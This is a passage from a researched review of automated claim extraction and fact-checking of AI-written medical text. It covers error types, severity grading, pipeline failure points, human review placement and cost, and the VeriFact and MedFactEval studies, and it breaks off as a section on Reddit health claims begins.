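# Human oversight of automated claim extraction and fact-checking in health, law and public information

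## How automated claim checking works and where people review it

Automated claim checking uses software to extract factual statements from a text or recording, compare each one with evidence, and report whether the evidence supports it. Most current systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The same kind of model often generates the text that needs checking, such as a note of a doctor's appointment, a summary of an interview, a legal argument, or a comment under a social media post. Mistakes in these texts can lead a doctor to restart a drug or an official to refuse an application. Organisations therefore have people review the software's output, but they differ a good deal in at what stage they do this and what they show the reviewer.

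Researchers commonly divide the software's work into three jobs, which are finding claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict. Following a single sentence through a system shows a few more.

### One sentence, step by step

The sentence, the patient and her medical record are all invented. Suppose a language model has drafted a clinic letter about a Mrs Hall, dated 20 April 2026, and the letter includes this:

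> She stopped warfarin on 3 March because of a stomach bleed and has had no bleeding since.

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent strokes. It slows blood clotting, which also makes bleeding more likely, so the date, the reason and the negation ("no bleeding") all matter in deciding whether Mrs Hall should take it again.

The software first picks out claims that evidence could settle. In a medical letter, for example, it drops the opening remark about how nice it was to see the patient and keeps the sentence about warfarin. Many fact-checking systems also discard claims that look too minor to check. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) removes that filter and extracts every claim it can. This seems safer in medicine, where a date that looks minor can decide a treatment.

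Next comes splitting. Researchers call the work of turning a text into separately checkable statements claim extraction, and a statement small enough to be true or false by itself an atomic claim. The warfarin sentence yields five:

1. Mrs Hall stopped taking warfarin.
2. She stopped on 3 March.
3. She had a stomach bleed.
4. The bleed was her reason for stopping.
5. She has had no bleeding since.

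Splitting a statement into separate claims helps prevent a model from passing the whole statement on evidence for only some of its parts, a recurring error with unsplit statements that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports. Splitting helps more when a sentence contains more claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) measured an accuracy gain of 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already atomic and 25.8 points on dense scientific ones. The fourth claim on Mrs Hall's list, the reason she stopped, is the easiest to miss. If the software omits it, the other four can all be true even though the letter gives the wrong reason (she might have stopped for a planned operation, for example).

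Splitting text into shorter claims makes them easier to check, but it also removes context, which makes them easier to misread. The software has to restore some of that context. It replaces "she" with "Mrs Hall", "3 March" with "3 March 2026", and "since" with the period from that day to 20 April. Without that period, claim 5 becomes "Mrs Hall has had no bleeding", and a true statement fails the check because the stomach bleed contradicts the shortened version. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a conflict between isolating facts and restoring their context.

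Then the software searches for evidence. Mrs Hall's file holds a drug chart with a last dose on 3 March, a report from 2 March describing a haemorrhage from a gastric ulcer, a ward entry reading "stop warfarin, GI bleed", and a clinic entry from 20 April reading "no further bleeding". A search for the phrase "stomach bleed" would find none of these. Systems therefore often combine word matching with a search for similar meanings, and pass the few best passages to the model that gives the verdict.

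Each claim gets one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence. Negations need particular care. If nobody had asked Mrs Hall about bleeding, the lack of any record of it in the file wouldn't support claim 5, and the right verdict would be "not enough evidence".

The system then has to combine the five verdicts into one. Under the strict rule used by Eldifrawi and colleagues, a sentence is false if any claim is contradicted, unverifiable if none is contradicted but at least one is unverifiable, and true otherwise. *CREDENCE* gives the same rule in one passage and a majority vote in another. A majority vote would pass a letter with the wrong date by four to one. Under the strict rule, however, a checker that wrongly contradicts 3% of true atomic claims will reject about 14% of true five-part sentences (1 − 0.97⁵), if its mistakes are independent.

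Last, the software writes an explanation. In Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, a good explanation names the error, corrects it and links to the source. A separate component scores each explanation out of 7 and sends back anything below 4. This loop improves the explanation but does not recheck the verdict, so a wrong verdict can come with a well-written justification, which may be all that a busy reviewer reads.

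### Errors in the text, errors in the verdict

Four kinds of error can get into the letter itself. An invention states something that no source contains. An omission leaves out a fact that matters. A distortion changes a real fact, for instance by losing a negation, altering a number or date, or dropping a qualification. A misattribution credits a statement to the wrong person, document or passage. Mrs Hall's sentence can go wrong in all four ways:

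| Error | Faulty sentence in the letter | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | She stopped warfarin on 3 March because of a stomach bleed and now takes apixaban. | No mention of apixaban, another drug against clotting |
| Omission | She stopped warfarin on 3 March. | A stomach bleed the day before |
| Distortion | She stopped warfarin on 3 March because of a stomach bleed and has had bleeding since. | No further bleeding |
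| Misattribution | She stopped warfarin on 3 March because of a stomach bleed, and her gastroenterologist has found no bleeding since. | Only Mrs Hall's own word that the bleeding has not returned |

Published studies define these categories differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, separate "hallucinations", which have no basis in the recording, from "factual inaccuracies", which contradict it. One example they give of a hallucination is a note recording "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, on reports of stroke procedures, also counts distortions as hallucinations, such as a blood vessel placed on the wrong side of the body. Wrong-side errors made up about 45% of the hallucinations it counted.

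Not every addition is an error, either. A letter telling Mrs Hall that warfarin slows clotting adds information that her record doesn't contain but that she may need. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* rejects existing error schemes because they penalise the explanations that make a text usable for patients.

Checking a letter claim by claim does not catch omissions, because there is nothing to check where a claim is missing. To catch the missing bleed, the software would have to split the record into claims and look for each one in the letter, and someone would still have to decide which facts from the record the letter needed. *The Warrant Gap* likewise states that its method does not solve the problem of half-truths, where each passage supports the claim but hidden context defeats it.

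The checker's verdict can also be wrong. It can reject a true claim. A model that finds the haemorrhage report of 2 March but overlooks the date might mark "no bleeding since" as contradicted, and a clinician who trusts that verdict might then delete a correct statement. The checker can also accept a false claim. If the letter wrongly gives the date as 13 March, the model might accept it because the record shows that she stopped in March. The wrong date is then marked as supported, so the next reader has less reason to check it. Systems also return "not enough evidence" for claims that the evidence settles. This verdict asserts nothing false, but it leaves true claims unsupported and false ones unchallenged, so someone has to check them again.

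### How often and how badly

An error's severity is the harm it does if nobody catches it. Rare errors can be more severe than common ones, so a count of errors doesn't show how much harm they do.

Draper and colleagues played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial AI scribes, which turn doctor-patient conversations into notes, and asked four doctors to rate the seriousness of each error from 1 to 5. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, but only 5.3% of them averaged 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies. An invented detail was therefore between three and four times as likely to be serious as a missing one. At those rates, every thousand errors would include about 44 serious omissions, 15 serious inaccuracies and 15 serious hallucinations, so omissions account for 60% of the serious errors. A clinician has more reason to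 worry about an individual invention than an individual omission, but a hospital trying to find most of the serious errors should look for what the notes leave out.

Grading hallucinations by severity can also change which system looks best. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five older language models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, mostly citations that the researchers could not verify, and 65 (13.0%) contained something that could change a treatment. Rates for individual models ranged from 73% to 100% for any hallucination and from 10% to 16% for content that could change a treatment. The models ranked differently on the second measure, but no pair differed reliably on it. Neither overall percentage describes ordinary use, because 45 of the questions deliberately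 named something that does not exist. Allaf and Ozcan also defined the severity tiers themselves, and they say that another reader might reasonably weigh an untraceable citation more heavily.

That last difficulty is general, because frequency is a count while severity is a judgement, and the choice of scale matters. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, by staff at a Japanese hospital, uses a two-grade scale from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which an error is major if it affects diagnosis or management and minor if it doesn't. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the twelve errors of context. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern matches Draper's. Draper and colleagues also tried an exponential score, under which one error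 rated 5 counts for as much as eight rated 3. That curve reflects a view, not dictated by the data, of how much worse a fatal error is than a troublesome one. Anyone who sets priorities for review has to take some such view.

### Where the errors start

A wrong verdict on Mrs Hall's letter might come from a bad split of the letter into claims, a failed search or a misreading of the right passage. The final answer looks the same in each case. Two studies from 2026 tried to trace errors to their origin.

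In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through a checker built on one small open model. The claims came from three public test sets, two based on Wikipedia and one (AVeriTeC) with real-world claims and evidence from the web. In one configuration, the system searched once per claim, and the search was almost trivially easy because the evidence stores held only material that human annotators had already picked out. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. For 16 of those, the correct answer was "not enough information". The other 62 had evidence, and in 56 cases the model had all of it when it gave the wrong verdict.

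The team then ran the same claims against the full collections, some 20 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the test set, and the errors moved:

| Errors on claims that had evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store, search missed it | 0 | 28 |
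| Search found it, selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| All the evidence delivered, verdict wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not fully comparable. For the web claims in the full collections, "delivered" means only that the search returned some passage from each cited page, which may not have been the relevant one. Still, the broad result seems solid enough: when evidence was easy to find, the problem was how the system used it, and when evidence was hard to find, the problem was mostly finding it. Controllers that planned questions and searched repeatedly made roughly two to nine times as many model calls and never recovered the lost accuracy.

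The safeguards caused some of the errors. Thirty-three claims had a definite answer and complete evidence but ended as "not enough information". In 15 of these cases, the model did not reach a verdict. In the other 18 it did, but an automatic rule overturned it. One rule required extra proof for claims that seemed to report someone's words, which it identified by looking for reporting verbs. It wrongly flagged a sentence about revenue that "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts this rule withheld had been correct.

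Negation also caused errors. For example, the system checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model reasoned in writing that the claim was false, but it gave its verdict as "supported". A safeguard detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Eight of the ten models the team compared, including one with 122 billion parameters, produced the same kind of contradiction.

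These proportions probably do not carry over well to other systems, because the team had used the 293 claims while developing the checker and the main results rest on a single model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Other systems can still use the method of keeping the retrieved passages, the model's verdict and the final verdict as three separate records. An auditor needs the original records because running the checker again may not reproduce them. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 requests a second time without changing them, 20 verdicts changed.

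Eldifrawi and colleagues studied how claims are split into sub-claims by working through examples from their own system. One claim was that from 8 October the UK government would combine its weekly flu and covid reports. The model split it into two sub-claims: that the government combined the reports, and that it combined the underlying data. The second was not in the original claim. The evidence showed that officials published one joint report but kept the data separate, so the checking step correctly marked the second sub-claim false. Under the strict rule, one false sub-claim makes the whole claim false, so the system labelled a true claim false even though every step after the split worked as designed. Eldifrawi and colleagues call this sort of error "not automatically detectable".

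In one failed search, the system retrieved a passage about Donald Trump's covid diagnosis for a claim about children in Mexico and organ theft. The verdict was "unverifiable", with an explanation that the evidence had nothing to do with the claim and a quality score of 1 out of 7. Software can detect this kind of failure, but not a misreading of relevant evidence. In another case, the model accepted a claim that the sun would bleach paper, even though the passage it was given explained that most paper yellows in sunlight.

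These are single cases, and the paper gives no rate for splitting errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, does. Its researchers compared 120 randomly chosen segments with their splits and found problems in only 11 (9%). Five had shifted the meaning slightly, three were incomplete, two left a reference such as "it" unresolved, and one was uninformative. None contained an invention or an omission. Correcting the flawed splits changed the scores very little. But *VetScore* measures an overall score, which a slight shift in meaning barely affects. The same shift can reverse the answer under a rule that judges a whole sentence false if one sub-claim is false. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but could have no effect or do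 harm when the labels were noisy.

Reviewers who see only the sub-claims and their verdicts cannot tell that a sub-claim was invented when the sentence was split, so they need the original sentence too. If they also see the retrieved passages, they can catch a misreading, but they still cannot know about a document that the search missed.

### Four places for a person

The most demanding arrangement is to have a person check every item before anyone uses it. Mrs Hall's doctor reads the letter against the record, corrects it and signs. This is a human in the loop in the full sense, because a person must act before the output takes effect. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a group of Taiwanese hospitals where nurses review, correct and confirm each handover note. In testing, the language model had sometimes produced an average body temperature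 that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened its instructions and kept the nurses' check, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs. The system now displays the measured values directly.

Checking only flagged items takes less reviewer time. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* suggests giving each generated statement a confidence score and flagging or suppressing those below a threshold. How well this works depends on recall, the share of real errors that the software flags, and precision, the share of flags that are real errors. Low precision wastes the reviewer's time, but low recall is in a way worse, because the reviewer never sees the missed errors and may take a short queue as a sign that the system is safe. This method would flag the flu-report error only if the model happened to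 give its split a low confidence score.

A third possibility is to release the output and check a small selection afterwards, known as a dip sample. The hospital might compare some of last month's letters with the records. This protects someone whose letter has already gone out only if that letter happens to be picked, but it shows how often the system makes errors, provided the sample is large enough. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample needs to be.

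The person affected may also have to correct an error. Mrs Hall gets a copy of her letter, sees that it wrongly describes her as still bleeding, and rings the clinic. She knows things that no reviewer does and has a strong reason to want the letter corrected. But she has to receive the letter, understand it and get someone to listen, and she can't correct a finding that nobody told her about. Another doctor may also have acted on the letter before she reads it.

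All four arrangements are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two forms from older research on aviation and monitoring: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when the advice is wrong. A doctor skimming Mrs Hall's plausible letter may not notice that the bleed is missing. If a checker has also marked the wrong date "supported", the doctor may accept that too. The report lists causes such as mental shortcuts, a belief that the machine is more likely to be right, and the extra effort of making a correction. The effect varies in strength with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result. Proposed remedies include periodic tests of staff, or "reliance drills", though Bengio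 and colleagues note that such methods depend heavily on the setting.

### When review pays

Review costs money, and a simple rule tells when it is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that an item contains an error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *H* the harm it does if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of reviewing one item. Review pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

The left side is the harm that review prevents, averaged over all items, including those without errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of items contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and each review costs £10. If an uncaught error does £5,000 of harm, review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £60 per item, six times its cost. If the harm is £200, review saves only £2.40 per item, less than it costs. Review breaks even when an uncaught error does about £833 of harm. When nobody can put an exact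 price on the harm, it is often enough to know whether it is above or below that figure.

Review can save more than it costs and still be insufficient. In the £5,000 case, the expected harm per item is £100 without review and still £40 after it.

The same arithmetic applies when people review only flagged items. Suppose software flags one item in ten and its flags include 80% of the real errors. The average review cost drops to £1 an item. In the £5,000 case, review now prevents £48 of harm instead of £60, and £52 gets through. In the £200 case, it prevents £1.92, so reviewing the flagged items is worthwhile even though reviewing every item was not. Where errors are expensive, flagging saves money but lets more harm through, and the savings may not go to the people who bear that harm.

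Of the four quantities, *d* is probably the hardest to know. Experimenters estimate it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. This overall catch rate can still be very misleading if reviewers are better at spotting some errors than others. In the invented example, the average harm would still be £5,000 if 95% of errors did £50 of harm each and the other 5% did £99,050 each. A reviewer who caught 60% of all errors, but only £50 ones, would have the same *d* as before, yet each £10 review would prevent only 60 pence of harm on average.

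## Checking AI-written hospital summaries against the patient's record

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened to a patient in hospital and what should happen now. One part, which American hospitals call the brief hospital course, recounts the stay. Language models can quickly write it by condensing notes from nurses, surgeons, radiologists and others, but checking the result takes longer. Mrs Hall's sentence contained five claims, whereas the typical AI-written hospital course in a Stanford University study contained 28 and was based on about 8,000 words of notes.

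*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically checks AI-written hospital summaries against the patient's record, and compares the system's verdicts with clinicians'. The study appeared as a preprint in January 2025, and *NEJM AI* published the final version that December.

### From notes to verdicts

VeriFact first splits the summary into propositions. The team tested a simple method that cuts the text at the end of each sentence and another in which a language model rewrites the text as atomic claims. The system splits every note in the patient's file the same way and stores the pieces, which it treats as facts, in a searchable database.

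For each proposition, the system looks for related facts. The best versions searched by both meaning and matching words, re-ranked the results with another model, and kept the top 50. A language model then compares the proposition with those facts and returns one of three verdicts with a short explanation. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the proposition. "Not supported" includes partial support as well as contradiction, so it is broader than the usual "contradicted". "Not addressed" means that the record doesn't mention the matter. The statement may be invented, or it may be something the doctor knows that isn't in the record.

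VeriFact gives the clinician a score sheet. In one example, the AI-written summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct yielded 30 claims, of which 27 were marked "supported", two "not supported" and one "not addressed". One of the "not supported" claims was that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, he was intubated for a procedure and the tube came out soon afterwards. The other was that he had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's explanation was that the retrieved facts did not mention cardiomyopathy, so by the system's own definitions the verdict should have been "not addressed".

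In the preprint, a single model (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged them. A hospital can run all of this on its own machines, but a model may favour machine-written prose. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above those written by humans, even when human readers preferred the human-written ones.

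The judge's explanations need checking as well as its verdicts. The instructions to VeriFact's judge include a worked example in which a patient's haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is 6.8%, and the sample answer describes this as "within normal range". That reason is wrong, because doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above, but the verdict is defensible because 6.8% doesn't indicate poorly controlled diabetes.

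### How the clinicians labelled the statements

The team drew 100 patients at random from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took the hospital course a doctor had written at the time and asked the model to write a new one. Splitting both texts in both ways gave 13,290 propositions in the preprint and 13,070 in the final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). They updated the dataset in August 2026.

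Three clinicians, from a pool of 25, labelled each proposition. They saw the propositions one at a time, without the summary each came from and without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it, and they could search the patient's notes as a PDF. The majority label became the standard. In 478 cases all three chose different labels, so two more physicians reviewed the proposition. If those two disagreed, they settled it in discussion with a third. All the labellers also co-wrote the study, though the blinding gave them little opportunity to favour either the doctors' text or the model's.

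The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, a clinician would need more than an hour to check a typical AI-written summary claim by claim. Few people on a ward would have time for that, and the checking would probably use up any time the model had saved.

### What 92.7% agreement means

VeriFact reached up to 92.7% agreement with the adjudicated standard, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues say this suggests that the system "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check a text against a record. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the final version.

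The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 88.5% comes from atomic claims and the 92.7% from whole sentences. More importantly, one figure compares clinicians with each other and the other compares the system with a majority vote, which is an easier target. Suppose two clinicians label a claim "supported" and a third dissents. Only one of the three labels departs from the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree. Disagreement between pairs therefore runs at about twice the rate of disagreement with the majority, and halving it gives a rough estimate of how the average clinician would have scored on VeriFact's test:

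| AI-written summaries | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the standard | Average clinician with the standard (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | about 94% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | about 92% |

The estimate is biased in the clinicians' favor because each one's own vote helped to set the standard. A fair test would compare each clinician with the majority of the others. Still, the system seems to do about as well as an average clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims.

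A system that agrees with an adjudicated standard reproduces what a small panel would conclude from the same notes, at a fraction of the cost. The panel's vote removes many individual slips, but the panel could still be wrong about the patient. Agreement also doesn't show that the system catches errors, because most statements in AI-written summaries are supported. In a batch where 90% are supported, a program that marked every statement "supported" would score 90% without catching any errors.

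### The verdicts that matter

Wrongly accepting a statement is the dangerous error, so the "not supported" verdicts matter most, but clinicians rarely agreed on them. For atomic claims from AI-written summaries, agreement was 88.7% among those that at least one clinician had marked "supported" and 34.0% among those that at least one had marked "not supported". Some of that drop comes from how agreement is measured, because when one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three pairs disagree. But the published figures imply that, across the whole dataset, all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about one in fifteen of the 3,402 statements that received the label at least once. The breadth of the label may explain part of this, since people can reasonably differ on what counts as partial support.

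Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact recognises supported statements well but tends to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". One of its best versions agreed with the clinicians' verdicts on 92.1% of AI-written sentences without ever using "not addressed". Merging the two negative verdicts raises agreement on atomic claims from doctor-written summaries from 64.9% to 79.2%, but hardly changes it on claims from AI-written ones. However, merging them removes a useful distinction, because a clinician has to correct a contradicted statement but may only need to find a source for an unmentioned one.

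In a later study, *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a different checker, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, on the VeriFact labels. About 8% of the statements were unsupported, and the model's most confident "not supported" flags had a precision of 0.29 and a recall of 0.18. In a thousand statements, 80 would be unsupported. The checker would raise about 50 flags, of which 14 would be right, and it would miss the other 66 errors. These figures are weak evidence about VeriFact itself, because the team set a strict threshold to suit their only use for the flags, which was choosing training examples, and because the model is about a ninth of the size of VeriFact's judge. But they show that a checker can be good enough to improve a summariser, as this one was, and still be very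 poor at identifying individual unsupported statements.

Many of VeriFact's wrong verdicts seem to come from its search of the patient's record. One version agreed with the reference standard on 70.9% of atomic claims from AI-written summaries when it retrieved five facts per claim, and on 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Agreement was still rising at that point. Restricting the search to the current hospital stay lowered agreement by about five percentage points.

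Even with the right facts, VeriFact's verdict can depend on the order in which it lists them. In one example, the claim was that a patient became confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. His doctors had attributed the confusion to infection, and one had noted that his pain medicines might have complicated it. A nurse had recorded the mix-up. When VeriFact listed the seven retrieved facts by relevance, its verdict was "not supported". When it listed them by date, which put the nurse's entry last, the verdict changed to "supported". Ordering made little difference across the whole dataset, so an average score doesn't reveal this instability.

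The August 2026 dataset adds verdicts from versions of DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and from a smaller Llama 3.1. These are open models from 2024 or 2025 with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist. A current model used as the judge would probably misread fewer passages, but it would not remove the limits that come from the design.

### What checking against the record cannot see

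Like any claim-by-claim check, VeriFact misses omissions. The AI-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the doctors' summaries, partly because the team's software heavily compressed the AI-written ones. A shorter summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, and it can score well even if it leaves out important information.

Liu and colleagues saw the effect when they used their checker to train a summariser. Their method picks pairs of summaries and trains the model to prefer the better one in each pair. It worked when rules kept the two summaries similar in length and content. Without those rules, the "better" summaries contained about 1.6 fewer claims than the "worse" ones, and the resulting model repeated itself more and included fewer supported facts.

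In the experiment, the share of unsupported claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the checker used in training, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with a separate judge, GPT-4o. A hospital that used the same checker to tune and audit its summaries would overestimate the improvement.

VeriFact can also miss errors that are already in the record. It instructs the judge to treat the notes as the truth, but real notes contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages copied from earlier notes. Even after a clinician corrects a mistake, the old note stays in the file and the search can still retrieve it. If an admission note lists a penicillin allergy that a later test rules out, the judge may well mark a summary that repeats the allergy as "supported".

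The opposite problem is a true statement that nothing in the record supports. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that doctors' summaries combine the notes with decisions made at discharge and the doctors' own inferences. It proposes checking whether the record supports each fact and whether the other summary, the doctor's or the model's, also contains it. The second check reveals omissions. VeriFact makes only the first check, and once a doctor has corrected a draft from memory or after talking with the patient, the text contains more that the record can't confirm. With the negative verdicts merged, agreement on atomic claims was 89.3% for AI-written text and 79.2% for doctors' text, so VeriFact should work best before the doctor edits the draft.

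Chung and colleagues propose showing the score sheet and explanations to the clinician responsible for the summary before the text enters the record. This is a human-in-the-loop design, although they also suggest letting software reject or revise drafts before any clinician sees them. They describe no routine audit of the clinician or the checker. The only audit so far is the labelled dataset, whose records date from 2001 to 2012.

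### Naming the essential facts first

MedFactEval, also from Stanford and with several of the same researchers, checks AI-written summaries against key facts chosen by physicians. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians read the discharge summaries of 30 patients and picked three facts from each that any good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or an essential follow-up. A language model could suggest facts, which the physicians could edit or discard. Ten models then voted on whether an AI-written summary included each fact and, separately, on whether it contradicted the fact.

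To test the panel, seven physicians judged the same facts in 60 summaries. For the summaries written with GPT-4o, the panel's kappa against the physicians' majority was 81%. A single physician, compared with the majority of the other six, averaged 67%. The VeriFact study lacked this fairer comparison. With only 90 facts per set of summaries, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 29 points. The result supports the team's conclusion that the panel is not meaningfully worse than one physician more strongly than it supports a claim that the panel is better. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 2 points, with a range from −11 to 15, and the low end is slightly past the 10-point margin the team had set in advance.

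When GPT-4o wrote the summaries from a single prompt, they contained only 48% of the facts that physicians considered indispensable. A longer procedure, which revised the draft note by note and then checked it for unsupported claims, raised that to 65%. About a third of the facts were still missing, and a check like VeriFact's would not have flagged any of them. Some may never have been in the notes, since the physicians took the facts from finished discharge summaries, but a doctor relying on the AI-written summary would still lack them.

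This design moves the clinician's work from the end of the process to the beginning. In the pilot that Grolleau and colleagues plan, the treating clinician would name a few critical facts, and the panel would report whether the draft includes or contradicts them. Three facts take little time to write down, and writing them before seeing the draft should reduce automation bias. However, the panel would check nothing else. It would miss an invented allergy unless allergies were on the list, and it would miss the omission of a fourth fact that nobody had thought of. The two systems cover different errors, so a hospital could sensibly use both.

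### One judge or several

Using several models as checkers helps because they make partly different mistakes. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had five models check facts from summaries of cancer research against the original abstracts. The share of facts that the models accepted but experts rejected fell as more models took part. Agreement with the experts was highest, at a kappa of 0.67, when four of the five models had to accept a fact. The experts agreed with one another less, at a kappa of 0.43. Abstracts are shorter and tidier than a patient's file, so the best threshold for hospital notes may be different.

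A stricter rule also rejects more true statements. Suppose each of five models wrongly accepts one false claim in five and wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If three votes are enough to accept a claim, the panel accepts about 6% of false claims and rejects about 1% of true ones. If four are required, the figures become about 0.7% and 8%. In a summary where nearly everything is true, most flags would then be false alarms. Real models also share many mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

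The wider evidence on panels of models is mixed. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of general question answering in which a panel of small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did alone, and another, of patient record summaries, in which a single well-instructed model beat a panel. Adding models may not help much with omissions. In a test on patients' questions, five judges averaged 98% accuracy on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus but 68% on whether it had left something out.

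### How often summaries go wrong, and how badly

Published error rates depend heavily on who counts and how finely they split the text. Different models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence from the same clinical notes in a project called FactEHR, which Grolleau and colleagues cite. One error among 28 claims is a rate of 3.6%. If another model splits the same summary into 73 claims, the rate is 1.4%, although the summary is no safer. The most recent figures are these:

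| Study | Statements checked | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stenzl and colleagues, June 2026 | Facts in AI summaries of cancer research | 9.6% unsupported |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | Claims in AI-written hospital courses of 1,000 patients, before the extra training | 1.9% not supported by one judge's count, 11.2% by another's |
| Grolleau and colleagues, 2026 | Key facts in AI discharge summaries of 30 patients | 10–25% contradicted, depending on the system; 35–52% missing with GPT-4o |

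The middle row is the most sobering because both judges assessed the same claims, yet one found at least one unsupported claim in 18% of the summaries and the other in 59%. Doctors' own summaries also contain errors, so they are an imperfect benchmark. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports on a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 22 senior physicians compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which, and rated them as comparable.

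None of the rates in the table accounts for severity, except that physicians chose the key facts for their importance. *CARE* (2026) offers a scale that could fill this gap. It grades each statement in a hospital course for support (supported, partial or unsupported) and for importance (essential, relevant or not relevant), which distinguishes an unsupported statement about the final diagnosis from an unsupported minor detail. Scoring a summary as a whole is less informative, because a summary with one lethal dosing error could still score well. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), for instance, had experts score 104 summaries from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness.

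Some mistakes should rank as the most serious on any such scale because the next clinician is likely to act on them without asking again. Mistakes about drugs are the clearest example. Grolleau and colleagues describe a patient whose doctors had switched from one anticoagulant, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. The summary presented apixaban as a new treatment. Even if everything it said about apixaban were true, the reader would not know that the patient had already taken another anticoagulant, which may have failed. Dose errors are dangerous because they are hard to spot. "5 mg" and "0.5 mg" both read naturally, and nothing else in the sentence reveals the error.

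An invented allergy in a summary can keep a patient off the best antibiotic for years. A missing allergy can lead to death within minutes, and VeriFact would not flag it because it is an omission. Errors in negation can also cause harm. If a summary drops the "no" from "no evidence of endocarditis", a patient may get weeks of antibiotics for a heart infection they don't have. If it wrongly adds the "no", treatment for a real infection may stop. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a search will retrieve much the same passages for both, and catching the error depends on how the judge interprets those passages.

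Timing errors are easy to make because a hospital record is written over time, and a statement that was true on Monday may be false by Thursday. *CARE* counts a statement as unsupported if it says a value rose when it fell. The reverse mistake can also do harm. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, so a doctor who reads that it fell when it rose may restart a drug that the kidneys can't yet clear.

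Most of these errors change very little text, and checkers tend to miss small changes. Stenzl and colleagues altered about a thousand facts to three degrees, from subtle to contradictory, and the models accepted the subtle alterations most often. A misplaced decimal point would count as subtle by that measure, no matter how much harm it did.

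## Checking medical claims from patients' online posts

A program that checks a hospital summary can compare it with the patient's record, but a claim on an online health forum comes without one. To check it, someone has to work out what the writer meant, find relevant research, and decide whether that research settles the matter. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to do this with real posts from Reddit, a public discussion site, to find an upper limit on what automated checkers could achieve. They found that the clinicians often disagreed about what they were checking.

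### From a post to a searchable claim

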